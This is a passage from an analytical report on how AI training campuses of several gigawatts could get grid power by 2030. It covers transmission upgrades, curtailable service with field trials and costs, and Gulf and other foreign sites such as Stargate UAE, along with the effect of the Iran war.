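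Such a limit could still allow a larger campus if its owner split the load among several connections that would not fail together. Developers do not seem to regard 1 GW as a ceiling, since they have requested more than that for dozens of projects in the Texas queue.

Israel's Electricity Authority outlined rules in October 2026 that would set a much lower cap of 200 MW on each new data center and reserve another 1,000 MW for large facilities, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA, Four Partners Plan 200,000+ GPUs in Israel by 2030* (2026). Even the whole reserve would be too small for a campus as large as today's largest.

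### New 765 kV lines

New high-voltage lines could create more sites for multi-gigawatt campuses. According to MISO's slides, one 765 kV circuit can carry as much power as six 345 kV circuits. It also needs less land. Oncor's *A Smarter, Stronger Grid for Texas* (2026) lists a 200-foot-wide corridor for a 765 kV line, compared with 480 feet for the three double-circuit 345 kV lines that would carry the same power.

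Texas had no lines above 345 kV when ERCOT proposed a 765 kV network in January 2025. ERCOT's *2024 RTP 345-kV Plan and Texas 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan Comparison* (2025) describes 2,468 miles of new 765 kV lines and many smaller upgrades, together costing about $33 billion. The network could move 600 to 3,000 MW more between regions than a 345 kV alternative costing about $31 billion. The plan assumes peak demand above 150 GW in 2030, but ERCOT found that Texas would still need major parts of it if demand were 20 GW lower.

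ERCOT's plan calls for the core of this network by 2030, about five years after the study, which would be fast for new transmission. Planning and permitting alone can take up to seven years, according to the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell (2025). Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the typical total at around ten years. Texas may be faster because its lines need no approval from other states. The 765 kV lines planned in PJM often have to cross state borders, as do many of those in the 1,800 miles that MISO approved in December 2024. If MISO's lines take ten years from approval, they would open in late 2034.

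A campus drawing several gigawatts by 2030 needs existing high-capacity transmission lines, or power plants close enough to connect with short new ones. Gas plants are planned near Meta's Hyperion, but its expansion also includes long new 500 kV lines, which could delay the campus even if the plants open on time.

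## Accepting power cuts to connect sooner

Utilities build enough power plants and lines for the few hours of highest demand, usually on the hottest afternoons or coldest mornings. For most of the year, much of that equipment has spare capacity. A campus that cuts its draw in the peak hours can use this capacity without raising the peak, so a utility may be able to connect it years before new plants and lines are ready. Utilities call this arrangement curtailable or non-firm service. Under firm service, they plan to supply the full load at all times.

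### The Duke estimate

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much new load could fit onto the US grid this way. It used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that together account for 95% of the country's peak demand. Average demand in these areas was only about 53% of the peak.

For each area, the researchers assumed the system could serve no more than the highest summer and winter demand on record. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the limit as energy the new load would have to give up. They searched for the largest load that would lose a given share of its energy in an average year.

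| Share of energy lost | New load that fits | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The percentages are shares of energy, not of hours. Losing 0.25% of a year's energy equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but in the study the cuts last 85 hours in total and average about a quarter of the load. In 88% of the affected hours, the new load keeps at least half its power.

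At a 0.5% loss, PJM had the most room with 18 GW, followed by the Midwestern operator MISO with 15 GW. Texas and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central United States, came next with 10 GW each.

The study left out transmission limits, so it does not show that any particular site could receive this power. A campus could stay below the regional peak and still overload a nearby line. The researchers also ignored how quickly power plants can start and change their output. They warned that several large loads cutting their power use quickly could cause local voltage problems, and they called the result a first-order estimate.

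Some of the study's assumptions made its estimate too low. The study did not count the reserves that grid operators keep above the highest demand they have seen. It also assumed that a data center draws full power at every hour, which real ones do not.

All the new loads in a region share the same spare grid capacity. PJM could fit 23.6 GW of new load if those loads accepted losing an average of 1% of their electricity to power cuts. PJM forecast 30 GW of new data-center demand between 2024 and 2030. If all of it took curtailable service and nobody built new plants, the average loss would exceed 1%. The first campuses to connect would have few cuts at first and more as others joined them.

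A second Duke study, by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing, modeled how flexible data centers would change what utilities build over the next decade. According to Latitude Media, data centers that left the grid during the most expensive 1 or 2% of hours would cut new gas plant construction by up to 15%, or about 12 GW.

### Six sites in one utility's territory

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) covers much of what the first Duke study left out. It uses a real utility's transmission model to test a 500 MW data center at each of six undisclosed sites in PJM. Google funded the work and reviewed it before publication.

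Two sites near 500,000-volt lines could take the full load at all times. The other four could not:

| Site | Power available at all times | Hours of cuts a year | Longest cut | Deepest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 4 hours | 109 MW |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 4 hours | 113 MW |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 5 hours | 121 MW |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 16 hours | 281 MW |

*Cuts caused by transmission limits only.*

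The researchers estimated that a shortage of power plants would add about 32 hours of power cuts a year at every site. These cuts would come in two or three events of up to 16 hours each, mostly during extreme weather. The grid could still supply each site in full for more than 99% of the year.

They concluded that a flexible data center could reach full power in about two years, three to five years sooner than with an ordinary connection. They assumed that a major transmission upgrade takes five to seven years and that a standard connection takes two.

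It also requires the data center to pay for new generating capacity, because even with curtailable service, PJM lacks enough power plants for the rest of the load. At Koala, this meant 202 MW of gas generators on site and contracts with solar, wind and other suppliers elsewhere. A developer who cannot get gas turbines in time would lose much of the advantage.

### How a training campus can cut its power

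The simplest response to a power cut is to pause the training run. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state, so that they can restart it after a failure. Before a cut, they can save a checkpoint and stop the chips, then resume from it when power returns. This delays the run by the length of the pause plus the time needed to stop and restart.

Operators can also **slow the chips** by lowering the maximum power each one may draw. This takes effect almost immediately and doesn't require a checkpoint. It suits the many hours when the grid needs only a modest reduction, although a lower limit slows the chips more.

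**Moving the work** to another data center is easier for user queries than for training, because each query is a separate task. To move a large training run, the operator would need a second site with enough free chips and a copy of the run's data.

**Batteries and generators** let the computers keep running while the campus draws less from the grid. Batteries suit cuts of a few hours. For Hare, with its 16-hour cuts, the cheapest combination for the transmission limits included 155 MW of batteries that could run for four hours, 48 MW of gas generation and some reduction in computing.

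Brancucci and colleagues let each site reduce its computing by at most 25%, for up to 20 hours a year. A campus devoted to training could probably cut back much more, since no user is waiting for an answer, and would then need fewer batteries and generators.

### Field trials

Emerald AI, a company that sells software for adjusting data centers' power use, ran the first well-documented trial in Phoenix in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data center. Two local utilities set a target of 25% less power for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up.

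The software sorted jobs by how much each could slow down. Some could slow by up to half over several hours, while others, such as answering users in real time, had to continue at full speed. The software then paused jobs, gave them fewer chips or limited the chips' power. The cluster met the target on both test days. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its permitted slowdown. Jobs that trained a model from scratch were more sensitive to moderate power limits than the others.

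*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London that was smaller but harder. It ran 96 newer Nvidia chips, drawing 130 kW, for five days. EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests, some without warning, and the software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds and, in other tests, by 40% in about a minute. It also sustained cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed while flexible ones waited.

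The same paper describes a test during a winter peak in Virginia in which the operators moved 10% of a cluster's live user traffic to Illinois.

Phoenix was one of the first three field sites in DCFlex, EPRI's program for testing flexible data centers. The others were in Lenoir, North Carolina, and Paris, according to EPRI and Epoch AI's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Finds Surging Power Demand* (2025). The program had over 45 participating companies then and has more than 60 now. Emerald AI cut a data center's power use by 20% during simulated weather emergencies in an Oregon test, according to Construction Dive.

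These trials are good evidence that software can precisely control a mixed group of jobs, but weaker evidence that it could do so at a gigawatt campus. Most of the researchers who wrote the two papers work for Emerald AI. The Phoenix chips drew at most about 100 kW, roughly a ten-thousandth of the IT power at Colossus 2, and the researchers measured only the chips' power, not the power used for cooling.

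More importantly, the largest job in Phoenix used 64 of the 256 chips, so the software could always slow one job to protect another. If a single training run fills the campus, there is no lower-priority job to pause, so the operator has to slow or stop the whole run. That is simple in principle, but it changes the campus's demand by hundreds of megawatts at once.

The 96 MW Aurora data center in Manassas, Virginia, would be a larger test. EPRI, Nvidia, Emerald AI and their partners planned to open it in late 2026, with flexible power use built into its design. It would have nearly a thousand times the power capacity of the Phoenix cluster, but only about a tenth that of Colossus 2.

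### What the cuts cost

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, with 946 MW of IT power, cost $35.8 billion to build and equip. Spread over five years, that is $7.2 billion a year, or about $820,000 an hour. Colossus 2 got its power from turbines, but the figure is a reasonable guide to what an hour of lost computing would cost a similar campus on the grid.

| Share of energy lost | Cost if computing falls in line with power | Cost if the run stops for every cut |
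|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $18 million a year | $69 million a year |
| 0.5% | $36 million a year | $145 million a year |
| 1% | $72 million a year | $299 million a year |

The last column uses Duke's count of hours with any cut, because an operator who cannot slow the run would have to stop it even when a 10% reduction would have been enough. Restarting the run after each cut would add to the figures in both columns. At the 0.25% rate there would be about 50 cuts a year, and losing an extra half hour each time would cost another $20 million.

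Starting a year earlier is worth far more. If the chips would otherwise sit idle for the first of their five useful years, the delay wastes $7.2 billion. Connecting early would still be better even if power cuts took almost 20% of the campus's computing over the full five years. An owner who expected the delay would buy the chips later or install them elsewhere, and so lose less.

Brancucci and colleagues estimate the value from profits instead, assuming revenue of $8 million a year per megawatt and an operating margin of 45%. A campus with about 1.3 GW of facility power would then make a profit of $4.7 billion a year before the cost of the equipment. The margin is based partly on companies that mainly rent out data-center space, so it is a rough guide for an AI developer.

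They also estimate that batteries, generators and new capacity contracts add $1.2 to $1.4 billion to the lifetime cost of a 500 MW site, and that the owner needs to connect at least two years sooner to come out ahead. Pausing a training campus during power cuts would be much cheaper than buying enough equipment to run through every cut, but the campus would still have to pay for generating capacity where the grid is short of it.

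The hourly cost also explains why traditional demand-response programs, which pay customers to use less power at peak times, have little appeal. Giving up 1.3 GW costs the campus $820,000 an hour in lost computing, or over $600 per megawatt-hour, ten times the electricity price assumed earlier for Hyperion. A manager at Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, told Construction Dive that ordinary bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centers will respond. He thinks a faster connection can be a strong enough incentive.

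The effect on a training run depends on when the cuts come. A campus that stopped for all 366 hours in Duke's 1% case would lose 4% of the year. But cuts are concentrated in certain seasons, and a 100-day run would lose 15% of its time if all of them fell within it. That loss is still smaller than the uncertainty in the utilization assumed earlier.

### Services on offer

| Grid | Service | Status |
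|---|---|---|
| Southwest Power Pool | Non-firm service for up to seven years | FERC approved it in June 2026 |
| PJM, campuses next to a power plant | Interim service until upgrades are complete, or a fixed limit on grid use | FERC ordered PJM to offer it in December 2025 |
| PJM, other large loads | New services for flexible customers, including an interim one | PJM proposed it in November 2026 |
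| Texas | Controllable load, which ERCOT can turn down within agreed limits | Over 750 MW had registered by 2023 |

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) has the clearest offer. According to Utility Dive, customers can use available transmission capacity while they wait for the upgrades or power plants needed for firm service, but SPP can cut them off when lines are overloaded or in an emergency. The customer bears the risk of misjudging how many hours it will lose. SPP says a campus with its own generation nearby is less likely to lose power. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) also describes an SPP study process designed to reach connection decisions within 90 days.

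**PJM's** first flexible services are for "co-located" loads, such as data centers physically connected to a power plant that also supplies the grid. In December 2025, FERC (2025) found PJM's existing rules unreasonable, partly because they offered nothing to customers who could limit their use of the grid. It ordered PJM to add three services:

- an interim non-firm service, which a customer can use until the upgrades for full service are complete
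- firm contract demand, a fixed amount of grid power that the customer reserves
- non-firm contract demand, for which the grid does not guarantee delivery

For example, a 1 GW campus beside an 800 MW plant could reserve only 200 MW from the grid, but it would have to reduce its load if the plant failed. FERC largely upheld the order when it reconsidered the case in June 2026, according to the National Law Review.

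Large loads without a power plant beside them have had to wait longer. Howland reported that the plan FERC mostly rejected in October 2026 included an interim service for them. PJM's November filing contains a new version of that service, but FERC has not yet decided on the filing.

Texas has the longest experience with large customers that accept power cuts, mainly cryptocurrency mines. Norris and colleagues mention a mining company that at times cut its load by 95% and in one month earned more from reducing demand than from mining Bitcoin. AI campuses have much more expensive equipment, so their operators would not normally find such payments attractive. Separately, the state can disconnect new large loads in an emergency, whether or not the customer has agreed to flexible service.

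Google is the AI company most publicly committed to the idea. It has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the US Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. In August 2025 it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce power demand from machine-learning work in particular. Google also has an interest in the research, as it funded the six-site study and has since hired the Duke study's lead author.

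Utilities and data-center operators still disagree about who controls power cuts. The chief operating officer of Silicon Valley Power, a city-owned utility in California, told Construction Dive that the utility's ability to disconnect a data center that wants a faster connection is "non-negotiable." Data-center operators want to reduce power gradually because an abrupt loss could damage their hardware. Suddenly disconnecting a large enough campus would also be risky for the grid. A contract could address both concerns by letting the campus reduce its own power first and allowing the utility to disconnect it only if it fails to do so.

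### Exhaust from backup generators

A campus that runs diesel or gas generators during cuts moves some pollution to its own neighborhood, often in weather that brings the highest demand for power. Air permits may limit how many hours the generators can run. Brancucci and colleagues avoided the standby diesel generators that data centers normally keep for blackouts, but their cheapest designs still included gas.

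Pausing a training run produces no exhaust, so the objection applies mainly to campuses that have to keep serving users. It also matters less at the largest AI sites that have little backup generation, though these would have to stop computing during a deep power cut.

Flexible data centers could also increase emissions elsewhere for a time, because existing coal and gas plants would run more in off-peak hours. Ross told Latitude Media that this was possible, but expected emissions to fall in the long run as utilities built more wind and solar.

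### Longer cuts at a gigawatt campus

The Duke study's average cut of about two hours is a poor guide for one very large site. At Hare, transmission cuts averaged 8.8 hours each, though they totaled only 35 hours a year. The six-site study also covered only 500 MW loads, added one at a time in its main results. A 3 GW campus would be six times as large. At Hare, where only 154 MW is always available, such a campus would exceed the local limit far more often than a 500 MW site and would have to shut down almost completely in the worst hours.

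Curtailable service therefore cannot replace the lines needed to carry several gigawatts on an ordinary day, but it can help a campus make fuller use of the lines it has. Three short 345 kV circuits can carry about 5.4 GW, but under the N-1 rule a campus with firm service could draw only 3.6 GW, the amount two circuits can carry if the third fails. If the campus could reliably shed a third of its load within minutes, before the remaining circuits overheated, it could draw the full 5.4 GW. The London cluster cut its power fast enough for this, but nobody has shown the same control at a gigawatt.

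Regional generating capacity is less of an obstacle for a single campus. The Duke study found that the Southwest Power Pool has room for 7.7 GW of new load at a 0.25% loss, and a 3 GW campus would take about 40% of that. Two or three such campuses would use up the room unless they accepted deeper cuts or brought their own power plants.

By 2030, curtailable service will probably be most useful for covering a power shortfall of a year or two at a campus whose power plants and transmission lines are already under construction. Hyperion may have such a shortfall in 2028, before its first gas plants open. If Entergy had enough power except in peak hours, accepting cuts would let Meta run most of the campus for most of that year instead of leaving the chips idle.

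## Choosing a country or region: the Gulf states and other power-rich hosts

To draw 3 GW in 2030, a US campus that depends on new power plants and lines had to approach its utility by about the middle of 2026. A developer who missed that date could look for a country with more electricity to spare, or one that builds power plants faster. The requirements are the same everywhere:

| Requirement | For a campus drawing 3 GW at the meter |
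|---|---|
| Spare generation | 3 GW at every hour, including the hottest afternoon |
| Permits | Approval of the site and its power plants within months |
| Grid | At least three short 500,000-volt circuits, and a network that stays stable if the campus suddenly disconnects |
| Chips | About a million Nvidia GB300s, or fewer of a newer type, and US permission to export them |
| Security | Protection for $80 to $95 billion of buildings and equipment |

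*Chips and cost assume 2.1 to 2.5 GW of IT power, the power per chip at Colossus 2 and Epoch AI's cost estimate for Texas.*

### The 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE), that would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. Its subsidiary Khazna is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

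The other 4 GW had no confirmed users when construction began. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and others, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). A G42 executive quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* said the company was discussing all the remaining capacity with large US cloud companies.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, 2026, lists 0 MW in operation and projects that the first two buildings, with 200 MW of IT power, will open on December 1. The opening has been delayed at least once. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* said the 200 MW would come online in 2026, and the head of an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund later narrowed this to the third quarter (Kamel (2025), *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By June 2026 the target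 was the end of the year (TradeArabia (2026), *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*). In late October G42 still gave no exact date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

Epoch AI's median estimate for when the campus will reach its full gigawatt is January 2028. This is one of its weaker projections, because the latest satellite image it uses, from November 16, 2025, shows two partly built structures and no clear sign of others. Epoch assumes that eight more 100 MW buildings started over the following months and that each will take about a year and a half, like the first two. If all eight had started in December 2025, the campus could reach 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027.

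G42's own estimate was later. According to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42 expected in October 2025 to finish the gigawatt in three years, which would be October 2028. Developers rarely give later dates than outside analysts, and the war with Iran began after both the image and G42's estimate, so the end of 2028 is a more realistic date for 1 GW than January.

### How Abu Dhabi would power it

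G42 plans to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Two new projects meant for data centers are due in 2027. One is a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, which will cost about $980 million, according to the energy journal MEES. The other combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver 1 GW day and night (Enerdata). The batteries could supply the full gigawatt for 19 hours, enough to last the night. The panels produce only about a quarter of their rated power on average, so the project needs more than 5 GW of them to deliver 1 GW.

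Together the two projects can supply 2 GW. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release, uses a PUE of 1.18 for new data centers in the UAE, so Stargate UAE would need about 1.2 GW at the meter. PUE may peak higher in a desert summer, but even a PUE of 1.4 would leave 0.6 GW for other data centers.

The gas plant also shows how fast Abu Dhabi can add supply. Its owner signed the power contract in April 2025 and completed the financing in December, and the plant should open about two to two and a half years after the contract. Entergy's first two plants for Hyperion will take a little over four years from the application to regulators. Part of the difference is that Al Dhafra is an open-cycle plant, without the steam turbine that a combined-cycle plant uses to recover waste heat. This makes it simpler to build, but it burns more fuel for the same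 electricity.

The approval process is also simpler than in Louisiana. A single state company, EWEC, forecasts demand, plans capacity, buys the power and decides which plants run. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, credits this arrangement with letting the emirate adjust quickly to new demand.

The full 5 GW would be much harder to supply. UAE data centers used about 3 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 2% of the country's 173 TWh, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected them to use a little over 6 TWh in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use about 7.2 TWh a year at 70% of its capacity. The forecast is lower because it covers the ordinary market for rented data-center space, according to IT Business Net.

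Estimates of the whole campus's electricity use differ because the announcement did not specify whether the 5 GW includes cooling. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) says the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the country does now, which matches a total draw of 5 GW, including cooling, all year. IT Business Net treats the 5 GW as power for IT equipment alone and estimates 30%.

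The peak matters more than the annual total. In 2023, EWEC forecast that peak demand on its system would rise from 16.4 GW in 2022 to 24.3 GW in 2030, according to MEES. A 5 GW campus drawing 5.9 GW would add almost a quarter to the 2030 peak. EWEC plans to add 2.6 GW of open-cycle gas by 2027 and 2.5 GW of combined-cycle gas by 2028, and says it needs 9.3 GW of additional gas capacity in total by 2030 (Zawya's *EWEC forecasts nearly emissions free water production by 2031*). Some of the 9.3 GW would come from extending the lives of existing plants, so not all of it would be available for a new customer.

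A campus of that size could also endanger the grid if it suddenly disconnected. PJM lost about 4% of its load in July 2026 and recovered within minutes. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be about 5% of EWEC's forecast peak, and the full campus would be about 24%. Either would be a larger share of demand in winter, when people use less air conditioning. For the full campus, EWEC would need much stricter ride-through requirements or a design that keeps parts of the campus from disconnecting together.

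Energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States, and the local workforce is limited, according to Amelia Michael of the research organization GovAI, whom Epoch AI cites. But power is a small share of a campus's cost, so the higher price shouldn't deter a company that values an earlier start.

### Export licenses

The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips, so the Gulf states need its permission to buy them, while a campus in Texas does not. In return for access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

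The approvals have been limited. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. At Colossus 2's 2,280 W per chip, 35,000 chips need about 80 MW of IT power, or 40% of Stargate UAE's first phase. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* links these approvals to the Abu Dhabi campus.

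Epoch AI says reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of the best Nvidia chips a year. The first phase would use about one year's allowance. The next 800 MW would take roughly 220,000 to 270,000 Rubin chips, at 3.0 to 3.6 kW each including other IT equipment. That is more than two further years' allowance, so a site limited to these chips could not fill 1 GW by January 2028. By the end of 2030 it could fill 1.4 to 1.7 GW.

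US cloud companies may be able to bring in more chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would allow 500,000 chips a year into the UAE, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. On those terms, enough chips to use several gigawatts could arrive by 2030, but only if the American companies chose to install them in Abu Dhabi. A future US administration could also change the terms after the power plants and buildings are finished.

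### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reported.

Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in an April video that showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also been a target.

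In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (Epoch AI, April 10, 2026), Josh You estimated that if the conflict lasted many more months, the risk of disruption would be medium to high for Gulf data centers and low for American ones. He thought direct damage was less likely to stop projects than the perception that the region would remain dangerous after the war.

Events have partly confirmed this. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the 5 GW campus. Work on the first phase was expected to continue, with some protection against air attacks, but the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and underground sites or caverns in the northern mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.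 Reuters couldn't determine whether the changes would delay the project or raise its cost.

The split matters more than the attacks for estimating the largest campus. Buildings in different parts of the UAE would not count as one campus under Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, and would be hard to use for a single training run. The country could still build 5 GW in total while its largest site stayed near 1 GW. Spreading the load would also make it easier to connect to the grid, so the UAE might keep the new layout even if the war ended.

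**Shipping.** Most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, stopped when the war began. An April 8 ceasefire was supposed to reopen the strait, but traffic had not meaningfully resumed when You wrote his analysis the next day. Chips are light enough to fly in, but transformers, chillers and generators normally travel by sea. The UAE has ports outside the strait, so a closure makes deliveries slower and more expensive but doesn't stop them.

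The closure also raised energy costs for other potential hosts. It cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. American prices were stable because US export terminals were already at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid for more American gas. You expected existing data centers to keep running regardless, but thought that a 10 to 20% rise in total costs could lead developers to cancel some planned ones.

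Gulf investment has held up better than many feared. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*, written in spring 2026, described reduced AI investment as increasingly possible. You rated the risk to Gulf funding as high because oil and gas exports pay for it. By early November, regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 to $30 billion OpenAI financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

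OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2. The main one covers the state oil company's use of OpenAI's software, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). It is evidence that OpenAI's relationship with the UAE survived the war, but it adds no power to the campus.

You suggests that funding may be one reason for the Gulf's large projects, because AI companies plan data centers there to build ties with investors. If so, a company might build enough in Abu Dhabi to satisfy its partners and put its largest campus elsewhere. Gulf investors can also fund American sites, as the UAE has already agreed to do. Losing Gulf funding would slow some companies, but You puts it at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with worldwide AI capital spending that may soon exceed $1 trillion.

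### Saudi Arabia and other Gulf plans

Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans about 1.9 GW of data centers across all its sites by 2030. Its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were to open in early 2026 with up to 100 MW each, and in November 2025 it announced a 500 MW data center with xAI. Even if Humain put all 1.9 GW in one place, the campus would only match the size New Carlisle is due to reach in March 2028.

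There is little sign of a very large Saudi site so far. Epoch AI's June 2026 data on the largest AI data centers, which included projects under construction, listed none there. The data could easily omit a 100 MW building but would be less likely to omit a gigawatt campus.

Saudi Arabia has some advantages over the UAE. It uses more than twice as much electricity, so a large campus would strain its grid less, and it has a coast on the Red Sea, outside the Strait of Hormuz. But it needs the same US licenses and is also within range of Iranian missiles.

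The other Gulf projects are smaller. According to Chambers, Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment to the UAE includes a 200 MW expansion with Khazna, and the telecom company du is building a $544 million facility with Microsoft. Khazna's data center in Ajman is more than a year late and due in December 2026, according to Epoch AI, which used it to judge the pace of construction at Stargate UAE. The Gulf can supply loads of a gigawatt or more, as its aluminum smelters show, but none of these projects comes close to that size.

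### Other candidates

Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's data from November 2026, lists DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, as the only site outside the United States among the world's five largest by computing capacity, with 584,000 H100-equivalents. That capacity would need about 500 MW of IT power at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or more if the chips are older.

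Johor has grown quickly. Nusajaya had only about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. But Epoch's June timeline showed no further expansion after October 2026, so its present size is weak evidence of whether it can reach several gigawatts.

| Host | Site or plan | Power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | New Carlisle | 1.9 GW | March 2028 |
| Louisiana | Meta Hyperion | 1.6 GW | Early 2028 |
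| Texas | Stargate Shackelford | 1.4 GW | First building due around the end of 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi | Stargate UAE | 1.0 GW | 2028 |
| Johor | DayOne Nusajaya | about 0.5 GW | Running in November 2026 |
| India | Google, Visakhapatnam | about 1 GW | Investment planned for 2026 to 2030 |
| Norway | Stargate Norway, Narvik | 0.23 GW, with 0.29 GW possible later | First phase planned for 2026 |
| Alberta, Canada | Wonder Valley | 7.5 GW, starting with 1.4 GW | No firm date |
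| Queensland | Western Downs | 1.4 GW | Decision paused until 2027 |

*IT power for the first five rows and Queensland. The figures for India, Norway and Canada are as announced in 2024 and 2025 and may include cooling.*

Canada has plenty of gas and hydropower, but a large campus may not be able to get a grid connection. In June 2025, Alberta's grid operator limited new large loads to a combined 1.2 GW through 2028. A multi-gigawatt campus there would have to generate most of its own power, as many campuses in Texas plan to do.

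The Nordic countries have cool weather and cheap hydropower, which lower the running costs of a data center. After its expansion, the Narvik project would still be half the size of today's largest campuses. India has a far larger grid than the UAE, and Google's site there could reach the gigawatt range. The site would need to grow much faster than announced to set a record.

Epoch's June data listed no sites in Canada, the Nordic countries, India or Australia. The largest European site was in Sines, Portugal, where Microsoft was due to have about 470,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027, fewer than Johor already has. Epoch covers the United States better than other countries, so it may have missed some projects elsewhere.

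China has abundant electricity but fewer advanced chips, and Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Will the largest campus be outside the United States?

Opposition at home is a good reason for American companies to look abroad. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to change how it builds its campuses days after the November midterm elections. A country where one state company plans the power supply can offer more certainty than a county whose commission may vote against a campus. Abu Dhabi can also build a gas plant in about half the time Entergy needs.

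But American sites have a long head start. According to Kiplinger, the five largest AI data centers of 2030 would all be in the United States, in New Mexico, Texas, Wisconsin, Louisiana and Iowa. The fifth largest, in Cedar Rapids, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 2 million for Stargate UAE when it reaches 1 GW. The ranking covers only projects that Epoch AI already tracks, so a new campus could still enter the top five, but one outside the United States would have to start very soon.

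If the UAE kept its original single-site plan, reached 1 GW in October 2028 and then added 55 MW a month, the pace at Stargate Abilene, the campus would have about 2.4 GW of IT power at the end of 2030. If it reached 1 GW in January 2028, the date Epoch gives, it would have 3 GW. Hyperion could have about 2.6 GW by then if half of its second group of gas plants is ready. The Abu Dhabi campus could therefore take the record if it stayed on one site, got roughly twice G42's reported chip allowance and avoided further delays from the war.

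Those conditions are unlikely to hold together. If there is a one-in-five chance that the UAE builds more than 2 GW at one site by the end of 2030, and a one-in-four chance that such a site would be larger than every American one, the chance of both is 5%. An unexpectedly large campus in another country might add a few percentage points. The chance that the largest campus of 2030 will be outside the United States is therefore probably below 10%.

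## Comparing with earlier gigawatt-scale industrial loads

Several industrial sites drew 2 GW or more long before the first AI campus. Epoch AI's 2024 report put the largest energy-intensive plants at about a gigawatt at most, citing an Australian aluminum smelter that draws 850 MW. But the report also mentions a much larger load in a footnote, the Bath County pumped-storage station in Virginia, which can generate 3 GW and probably draws about as much when it pumps water uphill.

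The largest aluminum smelters and the plants that enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons are better precedents for a campus than a pumped-storage station, because they run day and night. A pumped-storage station pumps when power is plentiful and can stop when it is scarce.

### Oak Ridge and Paducah

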